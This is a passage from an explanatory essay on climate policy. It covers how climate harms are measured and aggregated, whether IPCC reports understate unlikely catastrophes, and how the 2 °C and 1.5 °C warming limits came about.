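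These worldwide figures don't show how unevenly the harm can be distributed. In the study behind the doubling between 1.5 and 2 °C, Asian and African regions account for 85–95% of the people exposed. An older estimate of coastal flooding, which assumes a sea-level rise of about 40 cm by the 2080s and better coastal protection, puts the number of people flooded each year at 93 million, 55 million of them in South Asia.

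In *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023), Timothy Lenton and colleagues estimated how many people warming would leave outside the "human climate niche", the average annual temperatures at which people have historically lived in the greatest numbers. About 9% of people, more than 600 million, were already outside it. They expected the policies then in place to lead to around 2.7 °C of warming late this century, which would raise the share to 22–39%. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C instead would leave about a fifth as many people exposed to unprecedented heat, an annual average of 29 °C or more.

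The study also links the people harmed to the people responsible. It estimates that the lifetime emissions of about 3.5 average people today expose one future person to unprecedented heat, and that this person tends to live where emissions per head are about half the world average. A total in dollars would not show this. The study's main weakness is that it judges what people will be able to live with by where people have lived in the past. People in a hotter place may adapt, and some of those who stay inside the niche may still lose their homes to floods.

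### Five measures applied to one atoll

A count of people leaves out other losses. In their 2004 concept paper, which the IPCC later reissued, Patwardhan and colleagues recommended five measures of harm that Schneider and two co-authors had proposed in 2000. They noted that cost-benefit calculations typically include only the first, losses in markets. The differences between the measures are easiest to see if we apply all five to an atoll that the sea has made uninhabitable, assuming that everyone leaves in time:

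| Measure | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Money | The value of the land, buildings and lost production, which is small on a world scale |
| Human lives | Possibly nothing |
| Quality of life | Forced migration, and the loss of a culture and its heritage sites |
| Species | The extinction of any plants or animals found only there |
| Equity | A heavy loss for people with low incomes |

The loss looks minor by the first two measures and grave by the third. None of the five rows is wrong. If a government disagrees with an analyst about the danger, it can at least see which row they disagree about.

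The concept paper also sorted outcomes into three categories. In the first, everyone loses. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet as an example. For these outcomes, it makes little difference whether one looks at total harm or at who is harmed, although people can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing them.

In the second category, particular regions, groups or ecosystems clearly lose and others are unlikely to gain. The authors called this a "reverse Pareto" test, after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They thought people could judge danger in such cases by rights, ethics or culture. An islander might argue, for example, that a people has a right to its homeland, whatever the land would sell for.

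In the third category, gains and losses are both widespread, as when harvests improve in cool countries and fail in hot ones. According to the paper, comparing costs and benefits could partly inform the judgment in these cases.

This is a sensible way to start, but the line between the second and third categories is oddly placed. The two groups of a billion people fall into the third category because the richer group gains. If poor farmers have a right not to lose their livelihoods to other people's emissions, it is hard to see why that right should weaken when somebody else profits. Many people would say that profiting from the harm makes it worse.

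An outcome's category can also depend on the measure used. Modest warming might belong in the third category when judged by money, since some countries gain, but in the second when judged by its effects on species. Analysts would therefore have to choose a measure before sorting outcomes, and that choice depends on values.

### What a total is good for

Governments trade some harms against others whether or not anyone adds them up. A health ministry that refuses to compare two programmes still has to fund one of them, and may save ten people when the same money would have saved a hundred. To add up harms, analysts have to state how much weight each one gets and apply those weights consistently. They can then compare the total with the cost of preventing the harm, which is why some countries use estimates of the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide when they assess policies.

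Looking only at who loses can also lead to absurd results. A rule that no one may be made worse off would forbid climate policy as well as climate change, because closing a coal mine hurts the miners. Somebody has to decide which losses are serious enough to object to, and how many people would suffer them surely matters.

One complaint about totals is that they leave things out. In 2001 the IPCC called its estimates of overall economic harm incomplete, partly because the studies behind them left out changes in extreme weather and many effects outside markets. Such omissions are a good reason to distrust a particular total, but better research could fix them.

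The objection about compensation is more serious. In the example, the richer group could pay each person in the poorer group $250 and still keep $250 each. If they did, hardly anyone would object to counting the result as a gain. But the plain sum is the same whether or not they pay. International law gives the losers little basis for claiming compensation. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they stated that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. They later agreed to create a fund for such losses, but contributions are voluntary.

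Equity weights would correct some of this by making the poorer group's losses count for more. But they depend only on income, so they don't reflect who caused the harm, although the IPCC wrote in 2001 that past contributions to greenhouse gases are crucial for equitable policy. They also do very little for small island states.

Smith and colleagues reported an estimate that, without planned adaptation, a sea-level rise of 80 cm could flood two-thirds of the Marshall Islands and Kiribati. The two countries together produce less than a thousandth of one per cent of the world's output. Equity weights count losses to poor people more heavily, but so few people live on these islands that, even if each dollar of their losses counted ten times, the loss of both economies would not show up in a worldwide total rounded to a tenth of a per cent.

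A government that wants the islands' loss to count needs a different kind of rule, perhaps that no country should lose its territory to other countries' emissions. The danger point would then be the warming at which the islands become uninhabitable, however small the effect on the total. Small island states argued similarly when they campaigned for a limit of 1.5 °C. This rule would not settle how much other people, including poor people elsewhere, should give up to keep the islands habitable. An estimate of total costs would help to answer that.

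## Whether consensus reports understate unlikely catastrophes

An estimate of total costs also depends on how it treats unlikely harms. Suppose some level of warming would cost the world 3% of its income with a probability of 95%, and 60% of its income with a probability of 5%. The expected loss, which weights each outcome by its probability, is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 60% = 5.85% of income. Slightly more than half of this comes from the unlikely disaster. An assessment that reported only the very likely outcome would put the loss at 3% without stating anything false.

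This average treats a dollar lost in a ruined world as no worse than a dollar lost in a prosperous one. The ε in the equity weights can correct for that if one applies it to good and bad futures instead of rich and poor people. At ε = 1, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 7.2%, and the disaster accounts for 61% of the harm. At ε = 2, it is as bad as a certain loss of 9.5%, and the disaster accounts for 72%. This is a *tail risk*, an outcome so harmful that it may dominate a decision even though it is unlikely. (The "tail" is the thin end of a probability distribution.)

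Critics of the IPCC argue that its authors, who have to agree with each other, tell governments too little about tails.

### What a "likely" range leaves outside

Climate sensitivity is the amount by which the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The Sixth Assessment Report gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C. Since "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, up to a third of the probability can lie outside the range. If that third were split evenly above and below the range, the chance of a sensitivity above 4 °C would be about one in six. The "very likely" range is 2–5 °C, which can still leave up to 10% of the probability outside.

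The table shows the eventual warming at three concentrations of carbon dioxide, from the standard approximation that each doubling from 280 ppm adds the same amount:

| Climate sensitivity | 450 ppm | 560 ppm | 700 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C (low end of "likely") | 1.7 °C | 2.5 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 3 °C (best estimate) | 2.1 °C | 3.0 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 4 °C (high end of "likely") | 2.7 °C | 4.0 °C | 5.3 °C |
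| 5 °C (high end of "very likely") | 3.4 °C | 5.0 °C | 6.6 °C |

A government that aimed for 450 ppm because it expected about 2 °C of warming could therefore end up with well over 3 °C, even if no one made a mistake.

### Fat tails and the infinite answer

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument that unlikely catastrophes should dominate climate policy. Probabilities fall as outcomes get worse, but damage rises, so the expected loss depends on which changes faster. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, probabilities eventually fall so fast that the worst outcomes add little to the expected loss, whereas in a fat-tailed distribution probabilities fall more slowly.

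Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that limited knowledge should raise the probability assigned to extreme outcomes. Researchers have limited evidence about how widely outcomes could vary, and allowing for error in their estimate of that spread gives the distribution a fatter tail, even after they have learned all they can from the data. He concluded that this uncertainty can easily outweigh the effect of discounting future harm.

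Suppose that each step up in severity is half as likely as the one before but does three times the damage. Each step then adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this means people should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

William Nordhaus, another economist, examined this result, which Weitzman called the "Dismal Theorem", and pointed out that it holds only under certain circumstances. Weitzman's version needs strong aversion to risk as well as a fat tail. The obvious objection is that losses have a ceiling, since nobody can lose more than everything. With a ceiling at 100% of income, the same example gives a finite answer:

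| Probability | Loss of income | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1/4 | 3% | 0.8% |
| 1/8 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1/16 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 1/32 | 81% | 2.5% |
| 1/32 (everything worse) | 100% | 3.1% |

The expected loss is now 9.7%. The objection rules out an infinite expected loss, but the two worst rows, with a combined probability of about 6%, still account for 58% of the total. The ceiling is also a value judgment. If the last row represents the end of civilisation, some people would count it as far worse than losing one generation's income, and counting it that way would raise the total.

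### The ice missing from the 2007 range

The dispute over whether the IPCC understates unlikely catastrophes began with its projections of sea level rise. In the Summary for Policymakers of its 2007 report, Working Group I projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range included the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but not the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea faster and faster.

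Observations already supported that possibility. The Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica had broken up within weeks in 2002, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing models could reproduce neither event. *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 study by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues of how scientists make such judgments, reconstructs the IPCC's four options. The IPCC could use the flawed models with warnings, publish several rough estimates side by side, or present its figures as a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to calculate what it understood and assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate.

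*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. In passages excerpted by Grist, the paper noted that the IPCC's projected range of sea-level rise was narrower than in 2001, with a lower upper end. In effect, the IPCC had made the projection look more certain by removing the part it understood least. Its summary also omitted West Antarctica's contribution after 2100, although the ice there could raise sea level by about 5 metres. The paper said that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation or estimates based on observations instead.

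Working Group I's authors answered that several of these statements were misleading, in a letter noted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed out that the text of the summary did mention a larger contribution from ice. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people quote the numbers in a prominent table and ignore the qualifications, as had already happened with the 59 cm figure.

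The critics had the stronger argument. The IPCC may have been right in 2007 that it had no defensible number for the ice, but a table that ends at 59 cm doesn't look incomplete. The IPCC could have added one line labelling the figures a probable lower bound.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues see the sea-level range as an example of a wider habit, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. The thesis predicts errors toward understatement, whereas ordinary caution about being wrong would produce errors in both directions.

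One of two kinds of evidence that consensus reports understate climate change is a set of earlier *hindcasts*, studies that compare old projections with what later happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than in any of the models assessed in 2007. Temperature is weaker evidence of understatement, because the world warmed by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range but still inside it.

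The other evidence came from interviews between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who had assessed the ozone layer or the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. He attributed the difference to the fear of crying wolf.

Scientists have some reason for that fear. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. A spokesman said NASA would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

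Political pressure can't be the whole explanation, because scientists have also been reluctant to accept dramatic conclusions where no industry had anything at stake. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular. Statistical convention also makes understatement more likely. A researcher who requires 95% confidence before reporting an effect will rarely report one that doesn't exist, but will miss more real effects than a researcher with a lower threshold.

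James Hansen (2007) had made a similar complaint about "scientific reticence" on sea level. He granted that caution has its merits but warned that people might regret it if it helped to "lock in future disasters".

### Where projections ran too high

The record is more mixed than the phrase "least drama" suggests. Roger Pielke's hindcast, one of those Brysse and colleagues use, found that the First Assessment Report of 1990 projected more warming than occurred and that its median projection of sea level rise was also too high. Observed temperatures were in line with the projections of the next three reports taken together. The failed Arctic ozone warning also overstated the threat.

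The hindcasts also overlap, since several rely on much the same observations, and they cover at most two decades of projections that run to 2100. Brysse and colleagues also cite carbon dioxide emissions, which were then following the IPCC's highest scenarios, as evidence of understatement. Emissions have since grown more slowly, so they would probably not be cited as evidence today.

Sea level rise is the strongest example of understatement. Skeptical Science describes a later comparison that put the rise at 3.2 mm a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 mm. This example doesn't show that the whole field underestimates climate change. When an opinion writer claimed that scientists had badly underestimated its pace, Alexis Berg, a reviewer for Science Feedback, replied that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

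Some evidence also points the other way. A 2026 paper by Galiani and colleagues, quoted in The Spectator Australia, used language models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its Summaries for Policymakers, and then the Summaries for Policymakers with newspaper reports. At both stages the emphasis moved towards the more severe end, mainly because writers chose larger impacts from within the reported ranges. This doesn't contradict Oppenheimer and colleagues, because a summary can quote the top of a range when that top is itself too low, as anyone who repeated the figure of 59 cm did.

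### Counting degrees and counting scenarios

Another way to look for neglect is to count what the IPCC writes about. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, searched the main volumes of the Fifth Assessment Report and the special reports up to 2020 for every temperature in the form "X °C". They compared the counts with a published estimate of how probable each level of warming would be at 700 ppm of carbon dioxide:

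| Warming | Share of probability at 700 ppm | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C and above | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C and above | 10% | Less than 1% |

The gap shrinks if concentrations stay well below 700 ppm, and disappears at around 450 ppm. The probabilities also date from 2015, before researchers narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, so the estimated chance of 6 °C of warming is probably too high.

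Jehn, Kemp and colleagues extended the search to all IPCC reports up to April 2022 in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often. In the Sixth, only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C, and 49% were of 1.5 °C alone. Excluding the special report on 1.5 °C lowered the 1.5 °C share only to 45%.

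They then checked 60 mentions of each temperature by hand. Up to 4 °C, about 70–90% referred to a change in the global average. Above 4 °C, only 10–40% did, and the rest concerned things like local temperatures, so extreme warming is covered even less than the raw counts indicate.

Counting how often a temperature is mentioned is a poor way to measure how much research covers it, though. Governments adopted limits of 1.5 and 2 °C in Paris, and any sentence about meeting those limits adds to the count for low temperatures, even if it isn't about impacts. Readers of the team's online summary objected that impact studies rely heavily on RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that leads to more than 4 °C of warming.

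Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted scenarios instead. RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, made up about half of all scenario mentions in Working Group II's last two reports. Both counts can be correct, because "Crop yields fall under RCP8.5" adds to the scenario count but not to the temperature count, while "countries aim to stay below 1.5 °C" does the reverse. On the narrow question of whether the IPCC covers the impacts of high warming, the scenario count is the better guide, and it suggests much less neglect than 14% implies.

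### Two letters about the end of the world

Burgess and colleagues were replying to *Climate Endgame* (2022), in which Kemp, Xu and colleagues went beyond high emissions to ask whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Kemp and colleagues called the subject "dangerously underexplored" and proposed working definitions. For example, they defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems like food supply.

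They were most interested in how harms combine. For example, a cyclone might knock out the electricity grid just before a heatwave, killing people who would have survived either one alone. Studies of single hazards miss this, and few other studies cover it. One review examined 2,143 papers on health and climate and found that only 9% discussed the more extreme health effects or wider crises such as famine and conflict.

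Some of Kemp and colleagues' figures come from ordinary research. One study estimated that the probability of the four largest maize-producing regions all losing more than a tenth of their harvest in the same year was 7% at 2 °C of warming and 86% at 4 °C. Kemp and colleagues also projected that about 2 billion people could live in places with an average temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with 30 million now.

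"Climate Endgame" (2022) called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of the panel's fourteen special reports had covered. It also suggested that governments consider the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. The rule is useful when nobody can assign probabilities, but it ignores every outcome except the worst, so choosing it is a judgment about how much caution is right.

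Burgess and colleagues agreed that researchers should study such scenarios, but disputed the claim that they are neglected. They also objected to the use of SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people, because it assumes a coal-heavy world with no climate policy. They considered SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end case. Under that scenario, warming reaches 2.1–3.5 °C by 2100, and they cite economic losses of about 2 to 15% of world output for that range. Average incomes would still more than double in most countries.

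They also described the harm that exaggerated fears can do. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In an international survey of young people, 45% said thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. These harms are real, but they come from how governments and the media used the forecasts, and they don't show that the risk is small.

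Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting high-emission scenarios does not measure how much research addresses catastrophe. High temperatures could follow from moderate emissions if the climate responds more strongly than expected, and a fragile society could collapse at lower temperatures. Their own projection supports the point about moderate emissions, because it corresponds to 2.8 °C of warming, well inside the range for the moderate-emissions scenario SSP2-4.5. Under that scenario, however, the world would reach 2.8 °C later, perhaps with fewer people in the hottest places.

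The reply also calculates the combined risk from five levels at which disaster could arise: emissions, the climate's response, impacts, social fragility and human reactions. If each has a 99% chance of going well, and they are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% figure for each level is an assumption. With 99.9% at each level, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. Kemp and colleagues add that the levels aren't really independent, implying that this raises the risk. But if each level has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 5%, and it could be as low as 1% if they tend to fail together. The example shows how small risks add up, but it doesn't estimate the actual chance of catastrophe.

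### The Sixth Assessment Report's answer

In 2021, Working Group I put unlikely disasters in a separate category, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". It includes ice sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, and warming well above the very likely range. The IPCC told governments that such outcomes cannot be ruled out and belong in any risk assessment.

The IPCC's 2007 table of sea level rise left out some of the possible ice loss, but a later report estimated how high the sea could rise with it included. For very high emissions, the later report gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. Its summary also said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 could not be excluded, because scientists understand the instability of ice sheets so poorly.

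This answers most of the complaint by Oppenheimer and colleagues, and an engineer choosing a site for a coastal nuclear power station can use it. But the IPCC had only low confidence in the processes behind the 2 metre figure and gave it no probability, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from it. The case also assumes SSP5-8.5, so Burgess and colleagues could fairly say that it combines an unlikely response of the ice with implausible emissions.

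Mike Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* discusses having experts state their individual probabilities, or vote, so that readers would see the disagreement. Advocates think that open dissent would make the IPCC more credible, while defenders of consensus worry that critics would use any minority view to dismiss the rest. Governments rarely use their existing right to have a dissenting view recorded.

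### Whether estimates are biased and how much caution is due

People who argue about "alarmism" often conflate two questions. The first is whether the IPCC's estimates tend to be too low or too high. Hindcasts can test this, at least for quantities that scientists measure every year, and they showed that past sea-level estimates were too low.

The other question is how much to do about an unlikely disaster, and no hindcast can answer it. The world will warm only once, and if no catastrophe follows, that outcome won't show whether the probability was 5% or 0.5%. Even a perfect estimate would leave the decision open, because people who agree about every probability can differ in their aversion to ruin. In the example with losses of 3% and 60%, suppose that a policy could halve the probability of the disaster to 2.5%. Someone who cares only about the average would pay up to about 1.5% of income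 for it, while someone with an ε of 2 would pay up to about 3.3%.

"Least drama" matters because it mixes the two questions. A scientist who asks for extra proof before publishing an alarming number treats a false alarm as worse than a missed warning, which is a case of inductive risk. Governments can't correct for that judgment if they don't know it was made. Shading estimates upwards to be safe has the same defect. Authors can avoid both biases by giving their honest probabilities, including rough ones for unlikely catastrophes, and letting governments choose how cautious to be.

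### Tipping points and the Seventh Assessment Report

Recent research has made some of these outcomes look more likely. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, like the type II thresholds of the 2004 concept paper. In October 2025, an international group led by Timothy Lenton, a co-author of *Climate Endgame*, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, which has a central estimate of 1.2 °C of warming. For similar reasons, the IPCC's experts had already lowered the temperature at which large-scale singular events become a high risk.

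Modellers preparing scenarios for the Seventh Assessment Report have judged a very high emissions path like SSP5-8.5 implausible, given cheaper renewable energy and existing climate policies. Climate Code Red (2026), a campaigning blog, dismissed this good news as "a lot of hot air". It argued that the heating effect of human activity is above the worst case even though emissions are following a middle path, because the scenarios leave out some influences and feedbacks. A blog is weak support for so large a claim, but it is right to distinguish emissions from warming, as Kemp and colleagues had already done.

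The IPCC received a proposal for a special report on tipping points, which Kemp and colleagues wanted to broaden to catastrophic climate change in general. Governments instead chose cities as the subject of the assessment cycle's only special report. But in Hangzhou in 2025 they agreed an outline for the Working Group I report that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points. The chapter's authors will have to decide whether to put probabilities on these outcomes or repeat that they cannot be ruled out.

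## The 1.5 °C report: assessing a limit that politics had chosen

Governments passed over a special report on tipping points, but in December 2015 they had asked the IPCC for one on 1.5 °C of warming, as part of the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. In the agreement, they promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. This was the first temperature goal in a climate treaty, and it came 23 years after Article 2. The IPCC had previously described how risks grow with warming without a treaty limit to work from, but this time it started from a number that governments had picked.

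### How 2 °C became the goal

The economist William Nordhaus seems to have been the first to suggest a limit of 2 °C. In 1975 he argued that warming of 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) points out that Nordhaus gave no data for this and called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". He later weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided and arrived at an optimum of about 3.5 °C, and by 2010 he had forgotten that he had suggested the 2 °C limit.

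The advisory group that proposed 2 °C in 1990 also warned of "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" above 1 °C, as Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts.

In 1995 a council advising the German government reached 2 °C by a different route. It took the highest global average temperature of roughly the past 800,000 years, 16.1 °C, and added half a degree of tolerance, for a ceiling of 16.6 °C. The average was then 15.3 °C, which left 1.3 °C of further warming. Adding the 0.7 °C of warming since pre-industrial times gives 2 °C. Without the half degree of tolerance, the same calculation gives 1.5 °C.

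The European Union's environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996. In a passage that Hare (2008) quotes, they added that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 ppm should guide efforts to cut emissions. At the IPCC's current best estimate of climate sensitivity, 550 ppm would eventually bring almost 3 °C of warming.

At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, leaders recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, and a year later in Cancún governments made this their official goal. Yet the IPCC had never endorsed it. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues wrote that no scientific assessment had ever defended or recommended a particular target. According to Jaeger and Jaeger, European politicians had for decades followed what they thought was a scientific view, while scientists treated the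 limit as a political matter. This meant that each group could attribute the value judgment to the other.

Jaeger and Jaeger still defend the 2 °C limit, but as a way for governments to coordinate. Strangers who have to meet in Paris without having agreed on a place will probably go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the others to think of it. A round, familiar temperature can help governments in the same way, even if nothing special happens at that temperature. The Jaegers thought 2 was a much better number for coordination than 1.5. Their argument is unlikely to persuade people who expect to lose their country at some level of warming between 1.5 and 2 °C.

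### "1.5 to stay alive"

The Alliance of Small Island States, which then had 42 members, was campaigning for 1.5 °C before Copenhagen and based its case on who would bear the harm. In a press release carried by the Solomon Times (2009), it said that this limit would require greenhouse gas concentrations below 350 ppm. Carbon dioxide alone was already at about 385 ppm, so the islands were asking the world to lower concentrations, which is much harder than slowing their rise.

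Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target* cites one account of the final hours in Copenhagen, in which Chinese delegates argued for removing 1.5 °C from the text. Mohamed Nasheed, the president of the Maldives, replied, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" Leaders kept 2 °C as the main goal and promised to consider 1.5 °C. In Cancún, governments agreed to review whether 2 °C was strict enough.

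No scientific ruling supported either the islands' number or the Europeans'. The Conversation's *1.5°C* notes that nobody had yet made a full scientific assessment of what was "safe".

### The structured expert dialogue

For the review, governments set up a "structured expert dialogue", which ran from June 2013 to February 2015 and let their delegates question scientists face to face. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), 73 experts took part, 30 of them from the IPCC, and delegates asked about 260 questions. Andreas Fischlin, one of the dialogue's two facilitators, credits the format in *A new science-policy interface* (2016) with letting delegates ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a written assessment.

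Some delegates asked what level of impacts was safe enough to meet the convention's objective. The experts answered that calling a level "safe" or "dangerous" implies a value judgment, and that current warming could already be unsafe for a village suffering severe impacts. This was the IPCC's usual position, but here the delegates could ask the experts what it meant.

The IPCC experts had more trouble with the difference between 1.5 and 2 °C because few studies had examined it, so they used a rough measure. They counted each step up the risk scale, such as from medium to medium-high, as one unit, and estimated that the extra half degree raised the key risks by half a unit on average. That average could mean that every risk gets slightly worse, or that half of them get a full step worse and the rest don't change.

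The facilitators concluded that governments should stop thinking of 2 °C as a "guardrail" with safety on one side. They proposed a "defence line" instead, an upper limit to defend while trying to stay well below it. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust but still wanted governments to push the line as low as possible. Unlike IPCC authors, the facilitators could tell governments what to do, because they were reporting on a process under the treaty. They were not entirely consistent, since they also wrote that 1.5 °C would come "closer to a safer 'guardrail'" after rejecting the guardrail idea.

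The dialogue's influence on the Paris Agreement is hard to judge. Fischlin describes the dialogue's final report as a basis for the negotiations. Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), a campaign newsletter, complained that Saudi Arabia and others had sidelined an agreement to send the conclusions to the negotiators. Both accounts could be accurate, because delegates who had attended the sessions did not need a formal message to know what the experts thought. The goal they adopted, "well below 2 °C", is quite close to the defence line.

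### What a temperature target can rest on

Some critics thought governments were arguing about the wrong quantity. David Victor, a professor of international relations who co-wrote a 2014 critique of the 2 °C goal, called it "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance" in an interview with National Geographic. He thought the number was too loosely connected to the damage people were doing to the climate.

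Knutti and colleagues compared temperature with other possible measures for a climate target and preferred temperature. They wanted a target that relates clearly to what people are trying to achieve, that scientists can measure accurately, that humans know how to control, and that is easy to explain. Greenhouse gas concentrations are easy to measure, but temperature would keep changing for decades after they stopped rising. The heat taken up by the whole planet is a good measure in physical terms, but over 90% of it goes into the oceans, where good records are short. Sea level responds so slowly that it would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures had stabilised. Global temperature also rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, so any temperature limit implies a limit on those emissions.

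None of this determines where the limit should be. Knutti and colleagues found little evidence for a worldwide threshold separating a safe climate from a dangerous one. Harm can still grow faster than temperature. They cite an estimate that very hot days become about six times as frequent with 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times with 2 °C. But as with the type I thresholds of the 2004 concept paper, a steepening curve has no natural point at which to set a limit.

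Knutti and colleagues compared choosing a target to agreeing on one speed limit for all roads. Accident statistics help, but people have to weigh deaths against journey times. They also raise a difficulty that the comparison leaves out. If the risk is high in some places and low in others, a limit based on the global average would leave half the world in danger.

They also thought the dispute between 1.5 and 2 °C did not matter for the time being, because both limits required very similar immediate decisions. This was good advice for a minister planning next year's energy policy, but less helpful to the islands, which needed to know which limit the world would still be aiming for in thirty years.

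### What the commission changed

In Paris, governments invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and on "related global greenhouse gas emission pathways". The panel accepted in April 2016 and approved the summary of *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. The report took the governments' value judgment as a premise, so it could assess what meeting the limit would require and what harm it would prevent without judging whether the limit was the right one.

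They compared it throughout with 2 °C:

| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of warm-water coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Sea level rise by 2100 | 26–77 cm | About 10 cm more |
| Share of people facing a severe heatwave at least every five years | About 14% | About 37% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
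| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

"Net zero" means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. The 1.5 °C report also estimated that the lower limit would spare up to 10 million people from risks from rising seas. By 2050, the limit could reduce the number of people both exposed to climate risks and susceptible to poverty by up to several hundred million.

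In 2015 experts told the dialogue that up to half of coral reefs might remain at 1.5 °C. By 2018 the IPCC expected only 10 to 30% of the reefs that still existed to survive that much warming. Governments had therefore chosen their limit on more hopeful evidence than they had three years later. The table compares 1.5 °C only with 2 °C, which makes a loss of 70–90% look like the good outcome.

The Paris Agreement does not specify how sure governments want to be of meeting the limit, so the report had to choose. It counted a pathway as compatible with 1.5 °C if it had at least an even chance of keeping to the limit or returning to it by 2100, but for 2 °C it required a two-in-three chance of staying below. The cuts of 45% and 25% therefore reflect different levels of certainty, and the gap between the cuts would be wider if the required certainty were the same.

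As with the Greenland ice sheet, the answer on the carbon budget depends on how much certainty people require. The 1.5 °C report estimated that from 2018 the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or 420 billion tonnes for a two-thirds chance. With annual emissions of about 42 billion tonnes, the first allowance would last nearly 14 years and the second 10.

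The report did not assess the total cost of meeting the limit either, because there were too few studies. A government deciding whether the extra half degree was worth avoiding therefore had detailed information about the harm it would cause, but only partial information about the cost of preventing it.

### Clean question or borrowed authority

The commission fits the IPCC's usual division of labour, which Knutti and colleagues also recommended for choosing a target. The governments that signed the treaty are responsible for the choice of 1.5 °C. Scientists who wanted to defend the number could do so under their own names, as Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann did in *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016). Zommers and colleagues say that earlier IPCC findings of increasingly high risks beyond 1.5 or 2 °C informed the Paris goal.

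Livingston and Rummukainen (2020), in *Taking science by surprise*, are less convinced that science and politics stayed separate. From documents and interviews with the report's authors, they conclude that politics framed the IPCC's work and that 1.5 °C acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation. They call the limit a "boundary object", something two communities share and can each use for their own purposes. In their account, the limit went from an unrealistic political target to a symbol of climate action.

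In 2015 Knutti and colleagues thought the debate about 1.5 °C was disconnected from what countries were willing to do. By 2018 researchers had already published dozens of pathways to 1.5 °C, largely because governments had asked. Governments were steering research, but some steering was overdue, since the dialogue had found that the people most at risk were asking about a temperature that few scientists had studied. The drawback is that researchers' attention is limited, which may help explain why the Sixth Assessment Report mentioned 1.5 °C so much more often than higher temperatures.

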